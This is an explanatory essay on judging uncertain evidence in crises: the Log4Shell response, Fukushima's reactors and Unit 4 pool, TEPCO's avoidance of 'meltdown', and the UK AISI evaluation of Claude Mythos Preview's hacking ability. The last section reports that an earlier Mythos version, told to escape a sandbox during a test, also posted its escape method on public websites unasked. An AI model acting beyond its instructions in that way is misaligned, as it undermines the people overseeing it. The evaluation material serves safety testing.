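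Hardly anyone had a full inventory of vulnerable systems for either Heartbleed or Log4Shell, but this mattered less for Heartbleed because outsiders could build one by scanning. With Log4Shell, each organization had to search its own systems and ask its suppliers to search theirs. Even the most skilled experts could not have done this for them in a week.

OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed with a few lines of code that worked the first time, though site owners also had to replace keys that someone might have stolen. Log4j's developers needed several attempts to fix Log4Shell, and many system owners could not install the fix until the makers of their other software had added it to their products. Researchers could report a month after Heartbleed that owners had fixed 73% of the vulnerable servers, whereas seven months after Log4Shell the Board could report only that many organizations had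 not finished.

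## Fukushima Daiichi: working out the state of the reactors

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, the missing information was inside three reactors that nobody could enter, rather than spread across thousands of organizations as it was with Log4Shell. A tsunami on March 11, 2011 cut power to the reactors' cooling systems and to the instruments that showed their condition. Fuel in all three melted within about four days. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), took two months to acknowledge this, partly because its engineers lacked data and partly because the company avoided the word "meltdown", which its own staff were already using.

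### How a reactor melts after shutdown

Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside long metal tubes called cladding. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive atoms it has created keep decaying and giving off heat. If cooling stops soon after shutdown, this heat boils away enough water to expose the top of the fuel within an hour or two. According to the plant's accident guide, fuel damage begins about an hour after the top is exposed, and the pellets start to melt about an hour after that.

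Very hot cladding reacts with steam, taking up the oxygen and leaving hydrogen, which can leak into the building and explode. The reaction also gives off heat, which speeds up the melting. Broken cladding releases radioactive gases that had collected inside the tubes, and melting pellets release far more. A thick steel pressure vessel and a larger containment around it separate the fuel from the building.

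### March 11 to 15

Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., and all three shut down automatically. Diesel generators replaced the lost grid power until the tsunami flooded them about 50 minutes later. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries. The times in the table come from the US National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), and the periods of core damage are later estimates.

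| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling system stops | March 11, about 3:40 p.m. | March 14, about 1:30 p.m. | March 13, 2:45 a.m. |
| Core damage | March 11, 7–10 p.m. | March 14, 6 p.m. to March 15, 4 a.m. | March 13, 3–7 a.m. |
| Fire engines first inject water | March 12, 5:46 a.m. | March 14, about 8 p.m. | March 13, 9:25 a.m. |
| Hydrogen explosion | March 12, 3:36 p.m. | None | March 14, 11:01 a.m. |

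Another explosion wrecked the building of Unit 4 on March 15, although that reactor contained no fuel.

### Why the emergency center misjudged Unit 1

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam flows from the reactor through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back down into the reactor. Before the tsunami, operators had been opening and closing a valve on one condenser to keep the reactor from cooling too fast.

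A safety circuit signals the condenser's four valves to close if a pipe breaks. It sends the same signal when it loses power. The valves can then close only if their own power lasts another 20 to 30 seconds. At Unit 1 the circuit probably lost power first, so the valves had time to close most of the way. A working group of the Science Council of Japan, in SCJ (2017), estimated that they closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Workers who inspected the condenser's tank after the accident found it still 65% full, compared with 80% normally, which supports this estimate.

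Unit 2 had a different cooling system with a similar safety circuit. Its valves seem to have lost power before the circuit could close them, so they stayed open and the system ran for almost three days.

Both control panels were dark, and the staff at first wrongly assumed that Unit 1's condenser was working and wrongly feared that Unit 2's cooling had stopped. At 9:15 p.m. the plant warned the authorities that water in Unit 2 would fall to the top of the fuel by 9:40 and that the pressure vessel could fail by 11:50. At about 10 p.m. workers read a gauge in the reactor building and found that Unit 2 had 3.4 meters of water above the fuel.

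Within two hours of the tsunami, the plant's engineers had forecast almost exactly when the water in Unit 1 would fall to the top of the fuel. A water gauge had briefly come back on at 4:42 p.m., showing 2.5 meters of water above the fuel. *検証結果報告書* (Tanaka, Sasaki and Nagasaki, 2016), an investigation that TEPCO commissioned from three lawyers, reports that by about 5:15 the plant's technical team expected the water to fall to the top of the fuel in an hour. TEPCO's later analysis put that moment at 6:10 and the start of core damage at 6:50.

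Later reports seemed to contradict the forecast. Some battery power returned at about 6 p.m., and indicator lamps showed that the condenser's outer valves were closed. Operators opened them at 6:18, saw and heard steam, and told the plant's emergency center that the condenser was running. The steam soon stopped. At 6:25 they closed one of the valves again, partly because they feared the condenser's tank had run out of water, but they did not tell the center.

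By 6:30 the operators were convinced that the condenser had failed. The emergency center did not fully understand this until 11:50 p.m., more than eight hours after the tsunami. The center's plant data display was dead, so the staff relied on telephone reports, which they copied onto whiteboards. The operators asked for batteries to open valves that would lower the reactor's pressure so that pumps could force water in, but the person who took the request did not realize how urgent it was.

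The water gauge also misled them. It came back on at 9:19 p.m., after workers connected batteries, and showed water 20 centimeters above the fuel. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) lists this reading as one reason the emergency centers at the plant and in Tokyo thought the condenser was working.

Such a gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate reference column of water, which should always stay full. Suppose the reference column is 5 meters high and the reactor water is 2 meters high. The gauge detects a difference of 3 meters and correctly shows a level of 2 meters. If heat then boils away 2 meters of the reference column, the difference shrinks to 1 meter and the gauge shows 4 meters, although the reactor has gained no water.

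At 2:30 a.m. on March 12, one gauge showed water 1.3 meters above the fuel and another showed 0.5 meters. Both readings were higher than the one from the evening before, even though nobody had pumped water into the reactor, which was a clue that the readings were wrong. TEPCO proved the error only around May 10, when workers refilled a gauge and found that the true level was lower than it had been showing.

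The mistake about the condenser also persisted after it was discovered. Tanaka and colleagues found that a notice the plant sent to the authorities at 1:12 p.m. on March 12 still listed the condenser as running, 13 hours after the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had realized it was not.

A correct diagnosis would probably not have saved Unit 1's fuel. Only about three hours passed between the loss of cooling and the first core damage, and nobody had practiced pumping water into a reactor with fire engines. In a drill two weeks before the accident, staff had rehearsed a total loss of AC power but assumed a generator would soon restart. But the misjudgment did delay the response. At 5:12 p.m., Yoshida had ordered preparations for other ways of injecting water, but serious work on connecting the fire engines did not start until near dawn the next day.

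Unit 3 is a useful comparison because its batteries survived, and operators could read its instruments for more than a day. They manually shut down its last cooling pump, fearing it would break, before they had a working replacement. The reactor then received no water for more than six hours, according to *Wrap-up and Recommendations* by the government's Investigation Committee. Yoshida did not learn of the shutdown for over an hour, and someone in the noisy emergency center then misheard "manually" as "automatically", which made the shutdown sound routine. At 6 a.m. Yoshida calculated by hand that the water had probably reached the top of the fuel at about 4 a.m.

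### Early evidence of core damage

Nobody could see the fuel, but there were signs of its condition outside the reactors. At 9:51 p.m. on March 11, radiation in Unit 1's building was so high that plant managers banned entry. From about 4 the next morning, radiation was also rising at the main gate. That afternoon's hydrogen explosion was further evidence that the fuel had overheated, since the most plausible source of so much hydrogen was hot fuel cladding reacting with steam.

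TEPCO's engineers reasoned in the same way. Unit 3's building exploded on the morning of March 14. In a video conference the day before, a senior specialist in Tokyo had argued that a lot of hydrogen must be escaping, because radiation in the building was high. Sakae Muto, a vice president, asked whether that meant the fuel was damaged.

Isotopes were also evidence of fuel damage. Fission produces radioactive iodine, cesium and strontium, and intact fuel rods keep these inside. INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), from the US nuclear industry's safety institute, records that water and soil samples contained all three. Organized surveys outside the plant began only on March 16, so these samples mainly confirmed the damage rather than revealing it.

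This evidence established that fuel rods had broken, but it was weaker evidence that the fuel pellets inside them had melted. The rods' cladding reacts quickly with steam at around 1,200°C, while the pellets melt at around 2,800°C, so a reactor can produce hydrogen and leak iodine before its pellets melt.

Radiation monitors inside the containments could distinguish burst fuel tubes from melted fuel, and they came back into use on March 14. Noble gases, such as xenon, escape easily because they hardly react with anything. If every tube in a reactor burst but the pellets stayed solid, at most about 2% of the noble gases in the fuel would escape. TEPCO's emergency manual therefore required staff to report a "core melt" when radiation in the containment reached the level expected from a release of 5%.

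The first readings were far above that level. Engineers used them to estimate what share of the fuel rods was damaged.

| Reactor | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 25%, later corrected to 30% | March 14 |
| Unit 1 | 55%, then 70% | March 14 and 15 |
| Unit 2 | 33%, later corrected to 35% | March 15 |

These estimates correctly indicated severe damage in all three reactors, but they were too low. TEPCO later calculated that most of Unit 1's fuel had melted and fallen to the bottom of the pressure vessel by about 6:50 a.m. on March 12, two days before engineers put the damage at 55%. The estimates may have been low because much of the gas had already escaped through vents, leaks and the explosion, leaving less for the monitors to detect.

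Before the monitors worked, officials could already have called melting likely, and some came close to doing so on March 12. Tanaka and colleagues thought it would have been unreasonable to declare a core melt without working monitors, which is fair for a formal finding.

### What TEPCO knew and what it said

| Date in 2011 | Public statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | TEPCO and the regulator accept that fuel may be melting | Most of Unit 1's fuel had already fallen to the bottom of its pressure vessel |
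| March 14 | TEPCO stops using the term "core melt" during the evening | A senior specialist had said in a video conference that Units 1 and 3 had melted |
| April 8 | TEPCO thinks it unlikely that pellets are melting out of the rods | Fuel had melted in all three reactors by mid-March |
| April 18 | The regulator reports melted pellets in all three reactors | Later analysis agreed |
| May 15 | TEPCO acknowledges that most of Unit 1's fuel melted | Engineers had just found the error in the water gauge |
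| May 24 | TEPCO acknowledges melting in Units 2 and 3 | Its engineers still could not say how much |

The early statements were more accurate than those that followed. On March 12 a spokesperson for the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, nearly confirmed a core melt. By that evening someone else was leading the briefings, and the agency's answers became more guarded. Staff at TEPCO concluded that the spokesperson had been replaced for talking about melting.

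Two days later, shortly before a press conference, Muto told colleagues that Unit 2's fuel could melt within two hours and its pressure vessel could fail two hours after that. While he was answering reporters' questions, a TEPCO press officer handed him a note with the words "core melt" and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want them used. The press officer later told Tanaka and colleagues that the order had come from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu.

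It remains unclear whether the government asked for this. Tanaka and colleagues inferred that Shimizu believed it had, but they found no direct evidence, and Shimizu's memory was vague. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesperson during the accident, denied that he or the prime minister, Naoto Kan, had made such a request, according to IEN's *Japan lawmaker denies pressuring TEPCO not to say meltdown*. Kan denied it too. The prime minister's office had learned of some announcements from the news and asked to see future ones in advance, and TEPCO may have read more into that request. A written record shows that the industry minister later told TEPCO, on April 10, to say "melting of fuel pellets", because "core melt" suggested that the entire core had melted.

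TEPCO avoided the term "meltdown" but sent the core damage percentages to the authorities on March 14 and 15, and government specialists could tell what they meant. Tanaka and colleagues therefore judged that leaving out the term had hardly any effect on evacuation orders. Local officials, though, could not have known that 55% core damage meant a meltdown.

For years afterward, TEPCO told a technical committee in Niigata Prefecture, where it owns another nuclear plant, that it had no definition of a meltdown in 2011. In February 2016, TEPCO admitted in *Notification and Reporting Status at the Time of the Accident* (2016) that its manual had contained the 5% rule all along. The Japan Times (2016) noted that TEPCO's staff should have reported the meltdowns almost immediately.

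*TEPCO reveals only handful knew meltdown manual existed* reported TEPCO's explanation that only a few employees had known of the rule. This is hard to accept because computer records show that a member of the plant's emergency team printed the manual on March 13, 2011, and that another opened it five hours later. The team also routinely stated in its notices when other readings crossed a legal threshold, but left this out when it reported core damage. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the staff had probably avoided the term on purpose. In a June 2016 statement (TEPCO, 2016), the company's president, Naomi Hirose, apologized for the instruction not to say "meltdown", which the company's leaders had given before he became president.

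Even TEPCO's engineers were still uncertain about the state of Units 2 and 3 in May 2011, when they published two scenarios for each reactor. If the water gauges were right, part of the fuel had melted but stayed in place. If the gauges read too high, as Unit 1's had, most of the fuel had fallen to the bottom of the pressure vessel. Using the word "meltdown" in March would not have removed this uncertainty.

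### From Level 4 to Level 7

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 to 7. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at Level 4 on March 12, then raised the rating to Level 5 on March 18 and Level 7 on April 12. Only the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had reached Level 7 before.

Some of the increase reflected real deterioration, since Units 2 and 3 still had working cooling systems on March 12. The Level 5 rating is harder to defend, because by March 18 all three cores had melted and large releases had already occurred. The top levels depend mainly on how much radioactive material escapes, and the regulator did not yet have a good estimate of that. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission later estimated that the release into the air was equivalent to 17 million curies of iodine-131. That is about 12% of Chernobyl's release on the same measure, although both accidents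 have the same rating.

### Where the melted fuel is

Radiation readings could show that fuel had melted, but not where it had gone. Engineers have had to infer its location from computer models of the accident, remote inspections and tiny samples. TEPCO's *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2016) lists a muon measurement at Unit 2 among that year's projects. Muons are particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. They pass through buildings, but dense material such as uranium stops more of them than water or concrete does, so a detector can reveal large masses of fuel much as an X-ray reveals bone.

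By 2016 experts presumed that most of the debris, a mixture of fuel, cladding and other reactor parts, had ended up at the bottom of the containments. *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026) reports that in 2019 a probe reached deposits near the bottom of Unit 2 and was able to grip and move some of them.

Staff of Japan's present nuclear regulator measured radiation around the thick concrete covers above the three containments (Hirayama, Kondo and colleagues, *１～３号機のシールドプラグ付近の放射線測定及び線量評価*). They estimated that far more radioactive material lay between the layers of these covers than anyone had assumed.

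The three reactors contain about 880 tons of debris (Ida 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*). By October 2026 TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. That month its engineers put a robotic arm into Unit 2's containment for a survey of about six months, which includes taking images of the underside of the pressure vessel (Jiji Press 2026, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*). They expect to collect several more grams from 2027. TEPCO plans to begin large-scale removal at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037 (Kim 2026, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*).

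## Fukushima Daiichi: the Unit 4 fuel pool and advice from abroad

TEPCO was slow to acknowledge that fuel had melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, while experts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) overestimated the damage at Unit 4. After an explosion wrecked the Unit 4 building on March 15, they concluded that its spent fuel pool had lost all its water, although the fuel was still under meters of water. This belief contributed to the US government's advice on March 16 that its citizens within 50 miles (80 kilometers) of the plant leave. Japan had evacuated only the nearest 20 kilometers.

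### Why experts suspected a dry pool

Used nuclear fuel gives off heat for years, so plants store it under water. Unit 4's operators had shut down the reactor for maintenance 102 days earlier and moved all its fuel into a pool on the fifth floor. The pool contained 1,331 used fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), according to the National Academies' 2016 report *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security*. These assemblies produced 2.26 megawatts of heat, more than the fuel in the pools of Units 1, 2 and 3 combined.

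Seven meters of water normally covers the fuel racks. If the fuel is exposed, its zirconium cladding can react with steam, as it did in the reactors. At about 1,200°C, the reaction can spread through the pool as a fire. The explosion had destroyed the roof and most of the upper walls, so radioactive material from a fire would have escaped into the open air.

Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, so the spent fuel pool seemed to be the only possible source of hydrogen for the explosion. The National Academies' committee calculated that steam reacting with only 3.4% of the zirconium in the pool, or about 45 assemblies' worth, could have produced a flammable mixture. On the day of the explosion, Japanese officials blamed the pool. Nobody could check, because the pool's gauges covered only the top 30 centimeters of water and had lost power, and radiation kept workers away from the fifth floor.

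### From a guess to congressional testimony

The NRC released transcripts of its telephone calls in February 2012. The Japan Times reported that on the first day of the accident, NRC official Bill Ruland complained that "we're dying in a sea of silence here." The agency relied heavily on TEPCO's announcements and the news. American officials also had grounds to distrust what they heard from Japan. *Mobilizing Nuclear Bias* (Cleveland 2014) quotes a call in which navy experts said the aircraft carrier Ronald Reagan had measured roughly 30 times the normal level of airborne radioactivity about 100 nautical miles from the plant, where they had expected to detect nothing.

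On a call early on March 16, one participant said that Unit 4 no longer had a pool and that its walls seemed to have "crumbled." Others were more careful. One said they were still trying to get an assessment from the site, and another described the situation as "a lot of unknowns." Later that day, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko told a congressional hearing that "there is no water in the spent fuel pool." He presented this as the agency's belief, but his wording ruled out a partly full pool.

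Cleveland, a sociologist who interviewed officials and nuclear experts involved in the response, describes the evidence that persuaded the NRC:

- Steam had risen from the building and then stopped, as if the last water had boiled away.
- Thermal images showed hot spots that might have been fires.
- A helicopter near the reactors measured 4 sieverts per hour on March 16, an extremely high dose rate.
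- Radiation beside the building fell by about 70% when workers cleared debris, which suggested that the explosion had thrown out pieces of fuel.
- Some of TEPCO's own engineers privately said that they thought the pool was dry.

Most of these observations had other possible explanations. The radiation could have come from the three badly damaged reactors nearby. Investigators later attributed fires in the Unit 4 building to lubricating oil. NRC staff acknowledged on March 25 that the radioactive debris might have come from Unit 3. The observations were also not independent, since a large release from the neighboring reactors could account for several of them at once.

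### The case for water

TEPCO insisted that the fuel was still covered, while Japan's nuclear regulator agreed with the NRC. The company argued that the fuel had not produced enough heat by March 15 to become exposed, and that radiation around the building was too low for the fuel to be uncovered.

A rough calculation supports TEPCO's first point. Heat of 2.26 megawatts evaporates about 1 kilogram of hot water per second, or 86 tonnes a day. The pool's surface is about 121 square meters, so its level would fall by 0.7 meters a day. The water first needed about two days to heat up, which left less than two days of rapid evaporation before the explosion, enough to remove little more than a meter. Even if the earthquake had splashed out another half meter, as TEPCO estimated, more than 5 meters of water would have remained above the racks.

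Jaczko's agency believed the water had "boiled or drained away," in the words of KPBS's *U.S. Warns Of 'Extremely High' Radiation At Plant* (2011). Boiling was far too slow to have emptied the pool, so if the pool was dry, it must have leaked. The leak would also have had to start before the explosion to explain the hydrogen. The earthquake could have caused such an early leak, but the crumbling of the walls could not, because it resulted from the explosion.

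A pro-nuclear blogger noticed the problem almost immediately. Responding to Jaczko's testimony in Atomic Insights' *Focus on food, water, shelter*, he cited a status report that put the pool at about 84°C on March 15 and wrote that the water would not begin to boil for at least another day. The reading is doubtful, since the National Academies' committee found that no temperature data were available for almost two weeks, but it is close to the 88°C at which the temperature levels off in the committee's model.

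TEPCO had filmed the plant from a helicopter on the afternoon of March 16, which was early morning in Washington and well before Jaczko testified. Its staff thought they could see sunlight reflecting off water in the pool. The company announced this at noon on March 17, which was 11 p.m. on March 16 in Washington, too late for the hearing. "That video doesn't confirm anything," Chuck Casto, one of the NRC's experts in Tokyo, told colleagues, according to a March 18 transcript, NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi ET Audio File* (2011). His objection was reasonable, since the reflection was visible in barely a frame and could have come from debris, but the video's poor quality was not evidence that the pool was dry.

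Casto could not easily ask TEPCO what else it knew. On the same call, he described trying to find out through Japan's defense ministry why the company was making its claims. According to Cleveland, TEPCO had invited NRC staff to work at its emergency center and then withdrawn the invitation, which further damaged the company's credibility.

The NRC reached its conclusion about the pool in about a day but took three months to withdraw it. In its *RST Assessment of Fukushima Daiichi Units* (2011), dated March 25, the agency judged it likely that the fuel had been "partially uncovered" in the first days and still identified the pool as the source of the hydrogen. At a June 15 briefing, staff said recent video and water samples made it unlikely that the pool had ever gone completely dry (NRC (2011)).

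### What kept the fuel covered

The hydrogen most likely came from Unit 3, where the reactor core had melted, and entered Unit 4 through the ventilation system. The explosion pushed the fifth floor up and the fourth floor down, so the gas had probably collected between them, below the surface of the pool. When workers later removed the fuel, they found no visible damage.

The pool also received water by accident. For the maintenance work, crews had flooded the reactor well, a large cavity above the reactor, and a pit next to it. Together these held about 1,500 cubic meters of water, slightly more than the pool. Gates separated the well from the pool, and the pressure of the pool water normally kept their seals tight. As the pool's level fell, the higher water in the well pushed the other way and leaked past the seals into the pool.

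The National Academies' committee estimated that 650 to 710 tonnes of water entered the pool this way between March 16 and April 21, about half the pool's volume. Workers began spraying water into the pool on March 20 and used a concrete pump truck from March 22.

The pool came closest to danger in April. Operators judged how full it was by the water level in an overflow tank. Some of the water they sprayed missed the pool and filled the tank through floor drains, so they added too little. The committee estimated that the water fell to less than 2 meters above the racks on April 13 and again on April 20. TEPCO's lowest estimate was 1.5 meters.

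The water that leaked into the pool was enough to add 5 to 6 meters of depth. Without it, the same amount of pumping would have left most of the fuel's length exposed by late April. These figures are uncertain because TEPCO's estimates of how much pumped water reached the pool differ by up to 940 tonnes. Still, the fuel was much closer to exposure a month after Jaczko's testimony than on the day he gave it.

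### Three assessments of how far the danger could reach

The NRC first told Americans in Japan to follow the Japanese government's instructions. On March 16, one of its top executives, Bill Borchardt, told colleagues that an accident like this at an American plant would call for a 50-mile zone, and the admiral in charge of the navy's reactors agreed, according to The Japan Times. Jaczko told Congress that the recommendation was based on what the agency would advise for a comparable accident in the United States.

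Britain's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, had to advise the government whether British citizens should leave Japan and whether to evacuate the Tokyo embassy. He assembled a scientific advisory group, which met five times between March 13 and 18, according to *JB's advice about Fukushima*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list. He later recalled that the group began with "almost no information," quoted in BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011).

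Beddington presented a reasonable worst case to the embassy by telephone on March 15. A listener's notes in *Fairly objective well-informed commentary on the nuclear reactors* (Atkinson, 2011) describe it as the complete meltdown of one reactor followed by a radioactive explosion, in which case the area to avoid would extend at most 30 kilometers from the plant. Another copy of the notes, in *Japan Nuclear Update* (Atkinson, 2011), gives 30 miles, or 50 kilometers. The transcript quoted by the BBC (2011) fits the smaller figure better, since Beddington called Japan's 20-kilometer zone "sensible and proportionate" and thought 30 kilometers would be extremely safe. The UK Government's *Japanese earthquake update* rejected comparisons with Chernobyl, where a radioactive cloud rose 30,000 feet.

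Two days later, Britain advised its citizens to consider leaving Tokyo. Beddington explained on March 18 that his concerns at the start of the week had mainly been about the reactors. He gave the fuel ponds as the first of two reasons for the change, according to Tozen Union's copy of the briefing. *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011) reported that events overtook Beddington's worst case within 24 hours and that this delayed the advice to leave.

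The criticism is only partly fair, because the pool had not drained. But the worst case did leave out the pools, and it was based on one meltdown when three had already occurred. An engineer in *JB's advice about Fukushima* argued that the larger fault was not stating the limits of the first assessment, so people lost trust when it changed.

Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, for a worst-case study. Kondo and other experts spent three days on it and delivered it on March 25. One scenario was a fire in the Unit 4 pool, which held about three and a half times as much radioactive cesium-137 as any of the three damaged reactor cores. They estimated that such a fire would extensively contaminate the area within 50 to 70 kilometers of the plant and create hot spots farther out that would require evacuation. If other pools also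 released their contents, the area for voluntary evacuation would include part of greater Tokyo. The government kept the study secret until January 2012. An adviser to the prime minister said there would have been time to evacuate and that publication might have caused needless anxiety.

| | NRC | Beddington | Kondo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2011 | March 16 | March 15 | March 25 |
| Main assumption | The Unit 4 pool is dry and three reactors are damaged | One reactor melts down and explodes | The fuel in the Unit 4 pool burns |
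| Distance from the plant | 80 km for US citizens | At most 30 km (50 km in one account) | Compulsory evacuation up to 110 km, voluntary up to 200 km |
| If other pools also fail | Not specified | Not included | Compulsory beyond 170 km, voluntary beyond 250 km |
| What happened | The pool still held water | Three reactors melted | No pool burned |

The distances differ mainly because the experts assumed different accidents. Kondo only needed to believe that the pool might run dry, and the water levels in April suggest that this was a sensible possibility to study. Jaczko had claimed that the pool was already dry, which a good photograph could have refuted.

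On March 20, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also modeled the effect on Tokyo. The team assumed the release of all the fuel in Unit 2's reactor and Unit 4's pool, along with half of the fuel in Unit 3's pool, and repeated a weather pattern in which the wind blew mostly toward the capital. The estimated dose at the US embassy over four days was 1.1 rem (11 millisieverts), high enough that American guidelines recommend considering evacuation or shelter. Cleveland points out that the model compressed long releases into short periods and left out contaminated food, so it could not show whether people could safely stay for months.

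### Measurements from the air

Radiation surveys were a better guide than models to what had already escaped. The US Department of Energy sent a team with aircraft-mounted detectors to Japan. Between March 14 and 28 it made 100 survey flights totaling 525 hours, and soldiers and vehicles took readings on the ground. The surveys found a hot spot 38 kilometers from the plant where radiation exceeded American guidelines for protecting the public. The hot spot was outside both Japan's 20-kilometer evacuation zone and the zone from 20 to 30 kilometers where people had been told to stay indoors.

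The worst contamination on land was northwest of the plant. Cleveland attributes it to a plume that blew inland for part of one afternoon, while for much of the early crisis the wind carried fallout out to sea. Japan later ordered evacuations in some places as far as 50 kilometers away. A circle of any size was therefore a poor fit. A 20-kilometer radius left out people in the path of the plume, while an 80-kilometer radius covered sixteen times the area and included many places that Japan never evacuated.

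Some residents of Namie, a town near the plant, had fled northwest into the plume. Japan had a computer system to predict where fallout would go, but officials did not use its results for evacuation orders because they had no reliable figures for how much the reactors were releasing. Even without those figures, knowing the wind direction would have helped people choose which road to take.

Measurements could mislead too. On March 21, an unexpectedly high reading about halfway between the plant and the American naval base at Yokosuka led the navy's reactor experts to recommend potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid, and voluntary departures for military families within 200 miles. Reviewers then compared the reading with other data and found it was an error or a brief spike.

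### Was the 50-mile advice a mistake?

The first argument against the advice is that the NRC adopted the more alarming explanation without directly observing the pool, even though TEPCO had given good reasons to think that the fuel was covered. The disagreement also did harm in Japan, where people were deciding whether to trust their government. The NRC had foreseen this and warned its staff on March 14 that inconsistent statements could undermine Japanese authority and hamper the emergency response.

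The NRC later defended its advice without relying on the claim that the pool was dry. In an October 2011 account that Cleveland quotes, the agency cited damage to three reactors, recently used fuel in Unit 4's pool, radiation that might drive workers away, and winds turning back toward land. It called the advice a conservative decision based on "limited and unverifiable information." These dangers were real on March 16, but the agency wrote the list seven months later, when it knew about its error, so the list cannot show how much each factor mattered at the time. The Japan Times concluded from the transcripts that the decision rested partly on the mistaken assessment.

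A stronger argument for the advice is that very few American civilians lived in the region, so asking them to leave caused little disruption compared with the harm they could have suffered if the plant had deteriorated and the wind had changed. Japan would have faced a much harder decision because it would have had to move far more people, many of them in areas that the tsunami had just devastated. The two governments could reasonably have chosen different distances even if they had agreed on every fact.

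The 50-mile advice was defensible as a temporary precaution, but the evidence did not justify the claim that the pool was dry. Jaczko could have told Congress that nobody knew how much water was left and still recommended 50 miles. He would have had no claim to retract when the pool turned out to contain water.

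## Claude Mythos Preview: a government evaluation published in six days

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and AISI, the British government's testing body, published its evaluation on April 13. AISI's staff had been able to test the model themselves, whereas American nuclear experts had to judge the Unit 4 pool without seeing into it. The results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. But AISI had tested an early version, and companies were already using a stronger one.

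### The announcement and the first reactions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase to find and repair flaws in their own software and open-source software.

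At first, almost all the public evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in seeming to have a powerful model. Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the creators of such a technology should not decide alone how people use it. The Spectator Australia called exaggeration unlikely, because Anthropic was sharing the model with its biggest rivals, who would soon have noticed.

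Financial authorities reacted within the week. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites an April 10 Reuters story that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had warned the heads of the largest American banks. The governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." British ministers also appealed directly to business leaders, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The American warning came before AISI had published anything, but it was a precaution that took little effort.

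Some early accounts were wrong. The same newsletter reported that Mythos had escaped from its sandbox (an isolated test computer), reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge, "all unprompted." According to Anthropic, the model in that test was an earlier version, and its instructions were to try to escape and send the researcher a message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

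The access restrictions also failed quickly. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that an unauthorized group had got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, reportedly by guessing its web address, as the Future of Life Institute noted.

### How long AISI had the model

AISI later described its April work as "pre-deployment testing", so its staff had the model before April 7. The date they first had it is not public. In January, a member of Parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access, and a minister answered that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

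According to the system card, Anthropic first let its own employees use an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review. AISI is unlikely to have received the model earlier, so its head start was probably no more than 42 days. The time from access to publication was therefore between six days and about seven weeks.

AISI had probably finished its main tests by the day of the announcement. The system card summarizes tests that an unnamed outside tester ran on an "early snapshot" of the model. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a second simulation involving industrial equipment. AISI reported the same two results six days after the announcement. If AISI was the outside tester, as seems likely, the six days were mostly the time it took to publish.

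Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI such early access to a later model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Hacking puzzles and a simulated company

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty, from technically minded non-expert to expert. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

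Each of these challenges tests only one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a product page from the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for its work designing and building them. In the range called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company's network and has to take it over completely. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

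Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

Mythos could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial controls.

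AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks by itself once it had access to them. The test ranges had no security staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools companies normally use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos was still making progress when it reached that limit, so its score is a lower bound on what it could do in the range with more computing power. Nobody knows whether this underestimate outweighs the effect of the missing defenders, which makes the model look more dangerous to a real company than it is.

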